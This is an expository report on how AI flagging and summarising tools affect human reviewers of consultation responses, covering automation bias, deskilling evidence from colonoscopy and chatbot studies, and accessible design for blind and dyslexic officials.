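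Some people also find it harder than others to dismiss a false mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. When they read with AI, they saw its marks before examining the original images. Inexperienced readers were certain that 63% of the falsely marked places were normal when they read without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. For very experienced readers, the overall figure was 63% both with and without AI.

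Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many assumed that the company had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might have missed. False alarms may encourage this belief, because a tool that flags so many harmless things seems unlikely to overlook a dangerous one. However, the Epic sepsis model raised many false alarms and still missed cases of sepsis.

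None of these experiments varied the number of false alarms while keeping the misses constant, so they can't justify a fixed limit on false alarms. The consultation team can instead set a limit based on its reading time. At the lower threshold, 1,320 of the 1,500 flags are false alarms, and reading all the flagged responses leaves 25 hours for unflagged ones. If the tool starts to flag 2,000 responses, reading them will use up those 25 hours. The team should then raise the threshold or find more time rather than quietly drop the sample of unflagged responses.

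### What to record while the tool is in use

Four measures can show how officials' behaviour changes over time. A fall in any of them could be a warning, but it could also have a harmless explanation.

| What to record | What a fall could mean | Harmless explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged responses that officials open | They no longer trust the flags, or have too many | Previews let them rule out obvious false alarms | Read a sample of the flagged responses that they skipped |
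| Time spent on each response, flagged and unflagged separately | They are skimming | They have had practice, or the letters are shorter | Check whether they still recognise planted reports |
| Number of unflagged responses that they read | Flags have become a filter | They have completed the planned sample | Compare the number with the plan |
| Share of the tool's decisions that they disagree with | They are approving decisions without reading | The tool has improved, or the letters are easier | Plant some wrong flags and some unflagged reports |

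Reading times are informative only if the team compares similar material read with and without flags. PRAIM's radiologists spent about half as long on examinations labelled normal as on others, but such examinations may be quicker to read even without a label. Reading times from the control group could have settled this, but the researchers had no way to record them. The consultation team can avoid this problem by recording reading times for a few weeks with the flags hidden before it switches them on.

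The team should record two kinds of disagreement with the tool separately. An official can reject a flag, or she can report a safety problem in a response that the tool did not flag. The second kind is more useful for finding problems the tool missed, but these reports drop to zero if nobody reads unflagged responses, even if the tool is missing many problems. An overall disagreement rate could hide that drop, because most disagreements will be about false alarms.

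Sánchez warns against judging performance by disagreement rates alone. A rate near zero could mean that the software gives officials no practical way to disagree. A high rate could mean that officials are rejecting flags without reading them because there are too many. The team can check for this by asking officials to explain each rejection in a few words, though the extra effort could discourage them from rejecting flags.

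The tool's behaviour can change even if the officials' doesn't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammogram software at 12 NHS sites. The software ran on 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care, and the researchers found that the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold. So the consultation team should also record the share of new responses the tool flags each week. If it falls from 15% to 5%, there may be fewer safety reports, or people may be describing them in words the tool doesn't recognise.

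The most serious warning sign would be officials recognising a smaller share of the planted reports. If this happens only when the flags are visible, the team can change how the tool displays them. If it also happens when the flags are hidden, officials may be tired or may be losing the skill, as some doctors in Poland may have done after their hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies.

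## Keeping the skill of unaided reading

If an official recognises fewer planted reports after a year of using the tool, she may have lost some of her ability to spot them, or she may be trying less hard because she expects the tool to flag them. A colleague who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned to spot them, which researchers in medical education call *never-skilling*.

These losses need different remedies. The new colleague needs training, and someone whose skill has faded needs practice. Someone who has stopped trying may recover within days of hearing that there will be no more flags.

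The form of a tool's output affects which skills people keep using. When the tool flags safety reports, officials still judge the reports but no longer search for them. Highlights also find the sentence that matters within a response. If officials read a summary instead, the tool does both the searching and the judging, and they practise only checking the summary, if they check it.

The best-known evidence that AI deskills people comes from software that takes over part of the search, by showing doctors where to look.

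### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The clinics were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

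The researchers compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the clinics got the software. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after that, to allow time for doctors to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths they no longer found were probably less serious, although there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

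#### Objections and replies

The study is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the clinics recorded no reason for more than a third of the examinations, so the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

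The clinics' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that hurried or tired doctors could have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

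The results with the software switched on strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those 734 patients, compared with 28.4% of patients before they had any software. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Detection was therefore about a quarter lower than expected with the software and a fifth lower without it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection in both cases. Deskilling could too, but only if doctors also became less thorough when the software was on.

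Budzyń and colleagues reply that they chose a short period so that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change for other reasons. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their reply to letters about the study, where they described the work as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That reply appears alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

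They also say deskilling may have inflated the benefits of AI in earlier trials, if doctors in the comparison groups had got used to the software. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system suggests that this can't explain the whole benefit. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that didn't.

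### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

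| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it arrived (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is still possible, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies counted different growths, however.

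The study provides less evidence about learners. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the whole group gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the study can't show what happens to someone who learns with the software from the first day.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If performance recovers soon after people stop using a tool, they have probably changed their habits or effort rather than lost a skill.

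But the other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no drop at a Japanese hospital where doctors switched back and forth between using the software and working without it. The hospital had installed it in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, doctors who had started with high detection rates even improved in the rooms without it. Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

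The Japanese patients may not have been as well matched as they seemed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors found more invasive cancers without the software, and they suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 such cancers without the software and 16 with it. They thought the patients had probably differed in ways the study didn't measure. If so, those differences could also have affected the reassuring result.

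Experienced doctors seem unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill after several months of using software that marks growths. Workload and patients may account for some or all of the Polish drop. Sánchez also concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

There is stronger evidence that being given answers can reduce people's unaided performance, at least briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others did so without AI. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave the model each problem's solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it at once.

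After about 10 minutes, the AI disappeared, and everyone did three more problems unaided. They could skip any problem. The table shows how they did on those last three.

| Task | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
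| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this with a test before participants had access to the AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

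In the reading experiment, which is the most relevant here, participants answered five practice questions for the SAT, a US university entrance exam, with or without AI, and then three more on their own. Using AI on five questions probably doesn't make an adult much worse at reading, so a difference in effort may explain much of the 13-point gap between the groups on the last three. If people had correctly answered every question they skipped, the gap would have shrunk by about half. Some of those who did answer may also have read less carefully.

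#### Answers and hints

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people who had AI how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the group without AI.

This could mean that hints are safer than answers, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it. Merely having access to the AI is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated. The test beforehand found no significant differences, but it had only three easy problems.

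The participants had less reason to try than an official does, because their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect may have worn off within an hour. It could instead build up over months of daily use, but nobody has tested that yet.

### Remembering a text and reading a new one

Several trials have tested people days after they studied with AI, but most measured what people remembered rather than how well they could read something new. *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with secondary school pupils. More than 400 pupils at seven English schools took part, according to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. Each pupil studied one history passage with a language model and another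 by taking notes, with or without the model.

Pupils tested three days later did better on passages they had taken notes on, with or without the model, than on passages they had only asked the model about. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) points out that the researchers didn't compare the two kinds of note-taking. The results therefore support taking notes, but can't show whether adding the model to note-taking helps or hurts.

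Other differences have shrunk over time. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), people learned from a book, the web or a chatbot. The book group scored lower at first, but its gap with the chatbot group had narrowed two weeks later. The researchers took this as a sign that people retain more of what they read in books.

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports a trial that tested unaided writing rather than reading. Fourteen days after a first session, 50 undergraduates wrote an essay without AI. Those who had used a language model in the first session scored 6.50 on average, and the others scored 6.23. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

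None of these trials shows whether people who rely on summaries for months become worse at reading a new document. Melumad and Yun's finding that summaries lead to shallower knowledge doesn't show this either, because someone can learn little from one summary and still be a good reader.

### The missing comparison

No trial appears to have compared how triage and substitute outputs affect people's later unaided reading. The closest experiment is one on chess that Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*. About 300 players sometimes got a signal that a moment in the game was important, sometimes got the best move as well, and played some games without AI. The experiment separates the effect of signals from that of answers, but it tests play during a game rather than skill after months of use.

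*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All of them received automated alerts, and the researchers studied what happened when students could also ask for help that revealed the solution. The experiment can show the effect of adding solutions to alerts, but not whether alerts themselves weaken skill, because everyone got them.

A trial for the consultation team's problem could randomly assign 400 caseworkers from several organisations to four groups for six weeks. One group would read without a tool, one with flags, one with summaries that link to the responses, and one with flags on four days out of five.

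Everyone would take an unaided test before the trial, the day after it ended and four weeks later. In the first part, they would look for ten known safety reports among 100 responses. In the second, they would judge whether each of 20 suspicious passages described a real problem. Half of each group would earn a bonus for correct answers. If the bonus closed the gap between groups, the lower scores would mostly reflect less effort rather than lost skill.

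The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

where σ is how much scores vary between people (the standard deviation) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 15 percentage points and δ is 6, *n* is about 98.

If people keep only the skills they practise, the flag group should do worse than the unaided group at finding reports but about as well at judging them. The summary group should do worse at both.

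### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term *skill reallocation*, in which people practise one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to the rest. They compare this to using a calculator. They think reallocation becomes unsafe if an organisation doesn't preserve the abilities people need when the tool is unavailable or misleading.

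The consultation team needs people who can read responses unaided even if the tool never breaks down, because the team relies on them to measure what the tool misses. Suppose a year's samples of unflagged responses contain ten safety reports. Officials who recognise 80% of reports would find eight. If that rate fell to 60%, they would find only six, and the team would think the tool had improved.

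#### Regular work without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled sessions with the AI switched off. In the same set of letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest such sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Polish clinics were already doing 47% of their colonoscopies without the software, and those were the examinations in which detection fell. The Japanese hospital had a similar arrangement and saw no decline. Working without the tool may not be enough if people never learn what they missed, and an ordinary colonoscopy doesn't reveal that. Planted reports can give officials that feedback.

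The consultation team can get some of this practice without any extra reading. It already plans to read 1,500 flagged responses and a sample of 500 others. It could shuffle 300 of the flagged ones with 100 of the others and hide the flags, which would give officials 20 hours of unaided work. About 9% of that batch would be safety reports, compared with 2% of the whole pile, so the practice would be easier than a real search.

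New officials should probably read a few hundred responses before they see any flags. No study has tested this, but the Norwegian doctors all had some unaided experience before they got the software, and their skills held up.

#### Reading before seeing the flags

If an official records her own judgement before the tool shows its highlights, she searches every response she opens. The experiments on this method measured errors during use, not skill months later, so the best evidence that it preserves skill is indirect. Pupils remembered more when they took notes than when they only questioned a model, and people who asked for hints did better later than those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked unaided, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

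The method protects only part of the skill if the tool still chooses which responses the official opens. It also doesn't help if she clicks "no" just to get to the highlights, so the team should compare first judgements with final ones.

#### Full reads chosen at random

The team could have the software pick one document in ten and withhold its summary until an official has read the whole document and written a few lines about it. She would practise finding and combining the main points herself, and comparing her lines with the summary would show what the summary left out. This is slow for long submissions, since ten 90-page documents might take a week.

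Choosing the documents at random matters because officials would otherwise tend to pick short or interesting ones. One in ten is only a starting point, because no trial has measured how many full reads it takes to maintain a skill.

#### Tests without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, because a rise in assisted performance can hide a fall in unaided performance. The team should run its first unaided test before it introduces the tool and, if possible, keep a few officials working without it. Without such a group, the team would face the same problem as the Polish researchers and couldn't tell the tool's effect from that of a busy winter.

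One official's score is a poor guide to whether she has lost the skill. If she recognises 80% of reports and takes two tests with 30 reports each, her scores could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. The average score of ten officials would differ by only about 6 points between tests, so the team should use that average to decide whether people need more practice. An official who does badly should take a second test before anyone concludes that she has lost the skill.

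The tests should also match the way each official normally reads. A timed test on scanned letters would measure whether a blind official could access the text, not how well she could judge it.

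## Designing for disabled readers

A blind official may judge safety reports as well as her colleagues, but only if she can get at the text. Many blind people use a *screen reader*, a program that speaks what is on the screen or sends it to a braille display. Sighted readers can glance down a page and stop at whatever stands out. A screen reader presents one item at a time, so its users skim by searching for a word or by jumping from one heading, link or *landmark* to the next. Landmarks are labelled regions of a page, such as the menu and the main content.

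In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 1,780 people described how they use screen readers. The table shows what they are most likely to do first when looking for information on a long web page.

| First step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Move through the headings | 67.8% |
| Search for a word | 12.5% |
| Read through the page | 9.7% |
| Move through the links | 6.7% |
| Move through the landmarks | 3.4% |

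Headings were slightly more popular in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), at 71.6%. WebAIM didn't control who answered either survey. In the latest one, more than half of the respondents lived in North America, and 58% rated themselves advanced users. Advanced users start with headings much more often than beginners do (72.1% compared with 41.4%), so the survey may overstate how common the habit is.

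People may also describe their habits inaccurately. Jobst (2009), in *An Exploratory Study of Screen-reader Users Navigating the Web*, watched four people look for information and found that they mostly scrolled through pages in order instead of searching. A 2009 study of four people can't overturn a survey of 1,780, but a design team should watch its own users read as well as ask them how they do it.

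### Headings and skip links

A skip link, usually the first link on a page, takes people straight to the main content. Skip links and headings are both triage outputs because they change what someone reads next without changing the text. Web designers have used both for more than two decades.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria at three levels. Accessibility laws commonly require levels A and AA, but not AAA. Criterion 2.4.1, at level A, requires a way to skip blocks of content that recur from page to page. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.1 Bypass Blocks (Level A)* gives the example of a news site with its main story in the middle of the page. Without a skip link, a keyboard user has to tab through about 40 links to reach the story, and a screen-reader user has to listen to 200 words first.

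W3C also accepts headings or landmarks as a way to meet this criterion. Vision Australia, which audits websites, has concluded that they aren't enough, because people who use a keyboard without a screen reader can't jump between headings. Its auditors now expect a skip link.

Criterion 1.3.1, also at level A, covers structure that sighted people can see. If a line in large bold type works as a heading, the page's code must mark it as a heading so that a screen reader can find it. Neither criterion requires an author to divide a long text with headings. Criterion 2.4.10 does, but it is at level AAA.

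The consultation dashboard could meet these criteria with little work. A skip link could take officials past the search filters to the first flagged response, and each response could have its own heading, so that one keystroke moves to the next response. But headings can mislead in the same way as flags. If the tool files the homeowner's letter under "Grants", an official jumping between headings to find safety problems will skip its mention of the flue that vents into the loft.

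### Summaries and simpler versions

W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* recommends a brief summary for long documents and media. A good summary helps people "quickly decide if the content is relevant to them and their current goal", which is also the purpose of an indicative abstract. W3C prefers a few sentences or bullet points to an executive summary, which is meant to cover the whole document. Headings can replace the summary for content under 300 words, so the homeowner's 60-word letter wouldn't need one.

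The pattern also allows for an easy-to-understand version of the document, which the person reads instead of the original. W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) lists a short summary of a long text and an easier version of it as alternative ways to meet the same need. Content can meet WCAG without following this advice.

WCAG's criterion on reading level, 3.1.5, is at level AAA. If a text requires more than nine years of schooling, ignoring names and titles, the publisher must offer a version that requires less or extra content that helps people understand the original. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.5 Reading Level (Level AAA)* notes that even highly educated specialists may have a reading disability such as dyslexia, and that no single text can suit everyone who has trouble reading. The working group chose reading level because it could find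 no way to test whether a text used the clearest language possible.

W3C's *Technique G86* describes one accepted way to meet the criterion, which is to provide a simpler summary beside the original. The author picks out the main ideas, rewrites them in shorter sentences and more common words, measures the reading level, and edits until it is low enough. The test for this technique checks only the reading level, so a summary could pass even if it contradicted the original, for example by telling parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs when the original told them not to.

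An accurate simplification can still leave out a condition. "Landlords must fit an alarm by 1 March" is easy to read, but wrong for any landlord a later clause exempts. Each sentence in an easy version needs to link to the clauses it is based on, and someone should check the version for missing exceptions as well as for long words.

Some people who struggle with a text don't need a shorter one. W3C also accepts a spoken version, illustrations or sign language. Someone with dyslexia who follows speech easily, for example, can listen to the whole submission.

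### Highlights that make no sound

Whether a blind reader learns that a sentence is highlighted depends on her software and on how the designer made the highlight. HTML, the language of web pages, has a "mark" element for highlighting text. In *Tweaking Text Level Styles, Reprised*, Roselli tested it with four screen readers on their default settings. NVDA said "highlighted" before the passage and "out of highlighted" after it. JAWS said "mark" and "end mark" in a raised pitch, and Narrator only paused.

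When VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, read a whole page aloud, it skipped any text that came before a highlight in the same paragraph. If the tool had marked the sentence about the flue in the homeowner's letter, a blind official would have heard about the flue but not about the neighbour's alarm. Roselli (2025), in *AX*, reported the fault to the developers of Apple's browser engine, who have since fixed it.

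Designers can also highlight text without the mark element, by changing only the colour of the text or its background. TPGi's *Screen Readers support for text level HTML semantics* notes that most of the screen readers it tested can report formatting, but none does so by default. A faded word therefore usually sounds the same as a black one. Browsers also have a newer way to draw custom highlights. According to a developer's update in W3C's *Figure out how highlights are exposed to the accessibility tree*, Edge and related browsers pass these highlights to screen readers on Windows and Mac, but not on Linux.

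Faded text can also fail people who have some sight. WCAG criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, sets a minimum contrast between text and background:

contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

*L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white scores 21, and text of ordinary size needs at least 4.5. The common web grey #999999 scores only about 2.8 on white, so a designer who wants several shades of fading has to fit them all into a darker range, where they are harder to tell apart. Some of Gu and colleagues' readers found even a grey within the limit too faint.

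#### Equivalents in sound and structure

Most visual cues have an equivalent that a screen reader can use.

| Visual cue | Equivalent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place in a ranked list | "Response 12 of 1,500" in the heading | Users can't glance ahead to see where relevance drops off |
| Coloured flag | The word "flagged" in the heading | An official may hear the flag before she has formed her own view |
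| Highlighted sentence | A link above the response that jumps to the sentence, or a spoken marker at each end of it | The link skips the context; markers interrupt the text |
| Faded words | Generated headings that outline the text | The headings may describe a passage wrongly |

TPGi's *Short note on making your mark (more accessible)* explains how to add spoken markers. The designer places phrases such as "highlight start" off screen, where a screen reader will still read them. This could work for one sentence in a letter, but it would be too disruptive for text that fades by degrees, because the shade can change several times within a sentence.

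tempertemper's *Bold and italics aren’t read by screen readers* recounts that the screen reader NVDA once announced emphasised words by default, but so many people complained that its developers switched this off. Spoken markers should therefore be optional.

Language models can also generate structure for a page that has none. *CORAL* (Kanchi, So and Gajos, 2026) describes an earlier system in which a model reorganised shopping pages into a cleaner hierarchy for screen readers. Generated headings need a label, such as "Tool heading: carbon monoxide", or an official may think the homeowner wrote them.

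No controlled trial seems to have compared these equivalents with visual marks. The closest evidence is from Jobst, whose four participants found information faster and succeeded more often on sites whose home pages met US federal accessibility standards. Those standards cover much more than headings, and the sites differed in other ways.

### When a substitute is the only access

Headings and jump points help only if the reader can use the text they lead to. Suppose a tenant sends a photograph of a scorched boiler with no description. A tool that was only allowed to direct reading could tell a blind official that the photograph is probably important, but not what it shows. Text beyond a person's reading level and PDFs that their software can't read present the same problem. A rule against substitutes would take away the only access some people have.

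These cases are common. WCAG criterion 1.1.1, at level A, requires a text alternative for images, but many publishers ignore it. According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, home pages have an average of 66.6 images, and more than a quarter of images have missing, repetitive or questionable descriptions. In the latest WebAIM survey, 85.6% of respondents said PDFs were likely to cause them significant problems, compared with 31.1% for Word documents. AI already fills some of these gaps, since 60.1% said they commonly use it to describe images and 37.1% to summarise pages or documents.

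The objection is right, but it doesn't justify giving blind officials a summary of everything. If a manufacturer's 90-page submission is a scan, software can convert it into text with headings, so a blind official can still read the submission itself. A description of a photograph replaces looking at it, and a summary replaces reading the text. The team should use the conversion that keeps the most of the source, and it can avoid some conversions by asking organisations to send Word files.

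Even a tool that only converts a document can drop text. For *Lost in Instructions* (2026), Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues interviewed 15 blind people about product manuals. One had followed instructions that a tool read from a two-column page, and realized the tool had mixed up the columns only because at least four steps were missing.

### What blind users could and couldn't check

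#### Rewritten manuals

The same researchers then watched seven other blind people try to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light. The participants also tried to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock and fix a fault in each. They could use the manuals and AI tools such as Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT, and were given about four times as long as sighted people had needed.

Only one participant, a former carpenter who assembled the ring light, completed any task without help. On average, participants got 48% of the steps right for the ring light, 11% for the organiser, 11% for setting the timer and none for the other tasks. The scoring was strict, because one mistake made every later step count as wrong. But the tools also made confident false statements in 64% of their responses, and about 80% of responses relied on colours, labels or figures even when participants asked for things they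 could feel.

The ring light's manual was an ordinary web page, so participants had read it with their own screen readers. This fits the idea that access to the source helps, although the ring light was also the easiest product, with five parts that felt different from one another.

People checked the tools' instructions by touching the product, asking again, or trying another app. They turned to volunteers on video calls as a last resort. Two of the 15 people interviewed deliberately compared several apps and acted only when the answers matched. That helps if the apps make different mistakes, but models can make the same mistake, as they did when labelling research papers.

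It is easier to confirm by touch that a button exists than to rule it out. The tool's instructions mentioned a button that didn't exist, and one woman kept running her hands over the device looking for it. She began to doubt herself instead of the instructions.

When participants asked the researchers for help, the researchers gave them one action at a time, explained how to hold the part, and described what they should feel afterwards. Participants then asked for clarification nearly 80% less often than they had with the AI. A substitute can therefore work well if it gives the reader a way to check each step. "Turn it until you feel one click" is better than "turn the knob" because a blind person can tell whether the click happened.

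#### One-sentence descriptions of a page

Kanchi and colleagues tested shorter outputs. Their browser extension, Coral, detects changes on a web page and uses a language model to describe each important change in a sentence. The user's screen reader then reads the sentence aloud. For example, after someone adds a laptop to a shopping basket, Coral may report that the basket now contains one item.

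Eight blind or low-vision people shopped on two mock websites, first with only their screen reader and then with Coral as well. On a five-point scale, they rated their ability to understand changes without exploring the page again about 1.4 points higher on average with Coral. Everyone used Coral second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Some participants stopped checking the results of their actions when they used Coral.

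Such descriptions can fail when their wording differs from the page's. Coral's description for one man mentioned "shipping method options", so he searched the page for "method", which wasn't there. A sighted person might have found the options anyway, but someone who navigates by searching needs the page's exact words. This is another reason for previews to quote the source.

The other man emptied his basket, thinking he was increasing a quantity. Coral reported the change correctly, but he ignored the message because so many earlier ones had repeated things he already knew. A tool that describes everything can train people to ignore it, much as frequent false alarms can.

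Several participants found a better way to use Coral. It made a ticking sound as soon as it detected a change, a few seconds before the model's description was ready. They learned to take the sound as a sign that something might need their attention, carry on with what they were doing, and replay the description if they wanted it.

#### Questions about scientific figures

*Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) presents a system for scientific papers. A large model describes every figure, table and equation once, in detail. When a reader asks a question, the software finds the relevant descriptions, and a small model on her laptop uses them to write an answer. She gets the detail she asked for without having to listen to every description.

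The researchers tested four small models on two papers, with nine test conditions for each. Scores ranged from 4 to 13 out of 18 on one paper and from 5 to 12 on the other. The models made mistakes even when the software had given them the right evidence. Three listed the Hanford detector as the first to be reached by a gravitational wave, although the wave had reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds earlier. The fourth swapped the two vertical axes of a graph.

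The system rejects answers that contain a number missing from both the question and the evidence. This catches some inventions but misses errors that add no new number, such as a reversed order or a swapped axis. Answers link to the description of a whole figure rather than to the fact behind each statement, so a reader has to search a long description to check one claim. If the description is wrong, everyone who checks an answer against it will only confirm the mistake.

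These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. No blind people took part, so the study can't show whether they would notice the mistakes that remain. They might have noticed one, because the model quoted evidence that contradicted its answer.

#### Exploring an image in layers

Researchers have looked for ways to make blind people more sceptical of faulty image captions. ImageExplorer, a 2022 system, let people explore an image by touch, in layers, instead of relying on a caption. *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants became more sceptical of the AI's errors. This is useful, but doubting a caption doesn't tell a person what is in the picture. Later research it cites found that blind users develop many ways of checking AI descriptions but still have trouble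 detecting errors without sight. Some explanations of AI decisions, such as heatmaps, don't help because they are also visual.

Kim and colleagues also found that accurate descriptions may not be enough. Ten blind or low-vision people listened to scripted descriptions of 3D models, asked questions, made clay copies and then proposed a change to the design. The descriptions gave participants a general impression, but not enough to specify a change, partly because participants didn't know which features to ask about. Similarly, an official who asks whether a photograph shows a boiler may get a correct "yes" without being told about the scorch marks.

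### Rules for the consultation tool

The tool should offer both the original and an accessible substitute wherever it can. A blind official should get the full text of each response, with headings and jump points, as well as a description of any image. An official with a reading disability should be able to hear the original and open an easier version beside it. If only a substitute is available, the tool should identify it as one, so that nobody mistakes a description of a photograph for the tenant's own words.

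Each reader should be able to choose the form she wants and change it from one document to the next. The tool shouldn't guess from her software that she wants summaries, or make her disclose a disability to get an easy version. She should also be able to turn off spoken markers and replay descriptions.

Each statement in a substitute should lead to a place in the source that the reader's own technology can reach. For a text, the substitute should provide a link that moves a screen reader to the exact sentence, and wording the reader can search for. A link to a tenant's photograph doesn't help a blind official check a description of it. She could compare the description with what the tenant wrote, but if a decision depends on the image, a sighted colleague should check it, and the team should set aside time for that.

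Some of the team's other safeguards need changes too. If the tool hides highlights until an official has recorded her own judgement, it must hide them from screen readers as well, or a blind official will hear "highlighted" too early. Reading times aren't directly comparable between someone who listens and someone who reads by sight, so the team should compare each official's times with her own earlier ones.

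W3C advises designers to include people with cognitive and learning disabilities in research, design and testing. They should include blind readers too. An automated check can measure contrast or find a missing heading, but it can't show whether someone will find a report of a gas leak. The team should ask disabled officials to use their own equipment to look for known safety reports. It should also plant a few errors in descriptions and easy-to-read versions to see which errors the officials catch.

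A small test can reveal common problems. If a fault affects one user in four, the chance that at least one of eight testers runs into it is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

The test has only about a 34% chance of finding a fault that affects one user in 20. Those users could easily be people with less common disabilities or software, so the tool also needs a simple way for them to report problems after the test.
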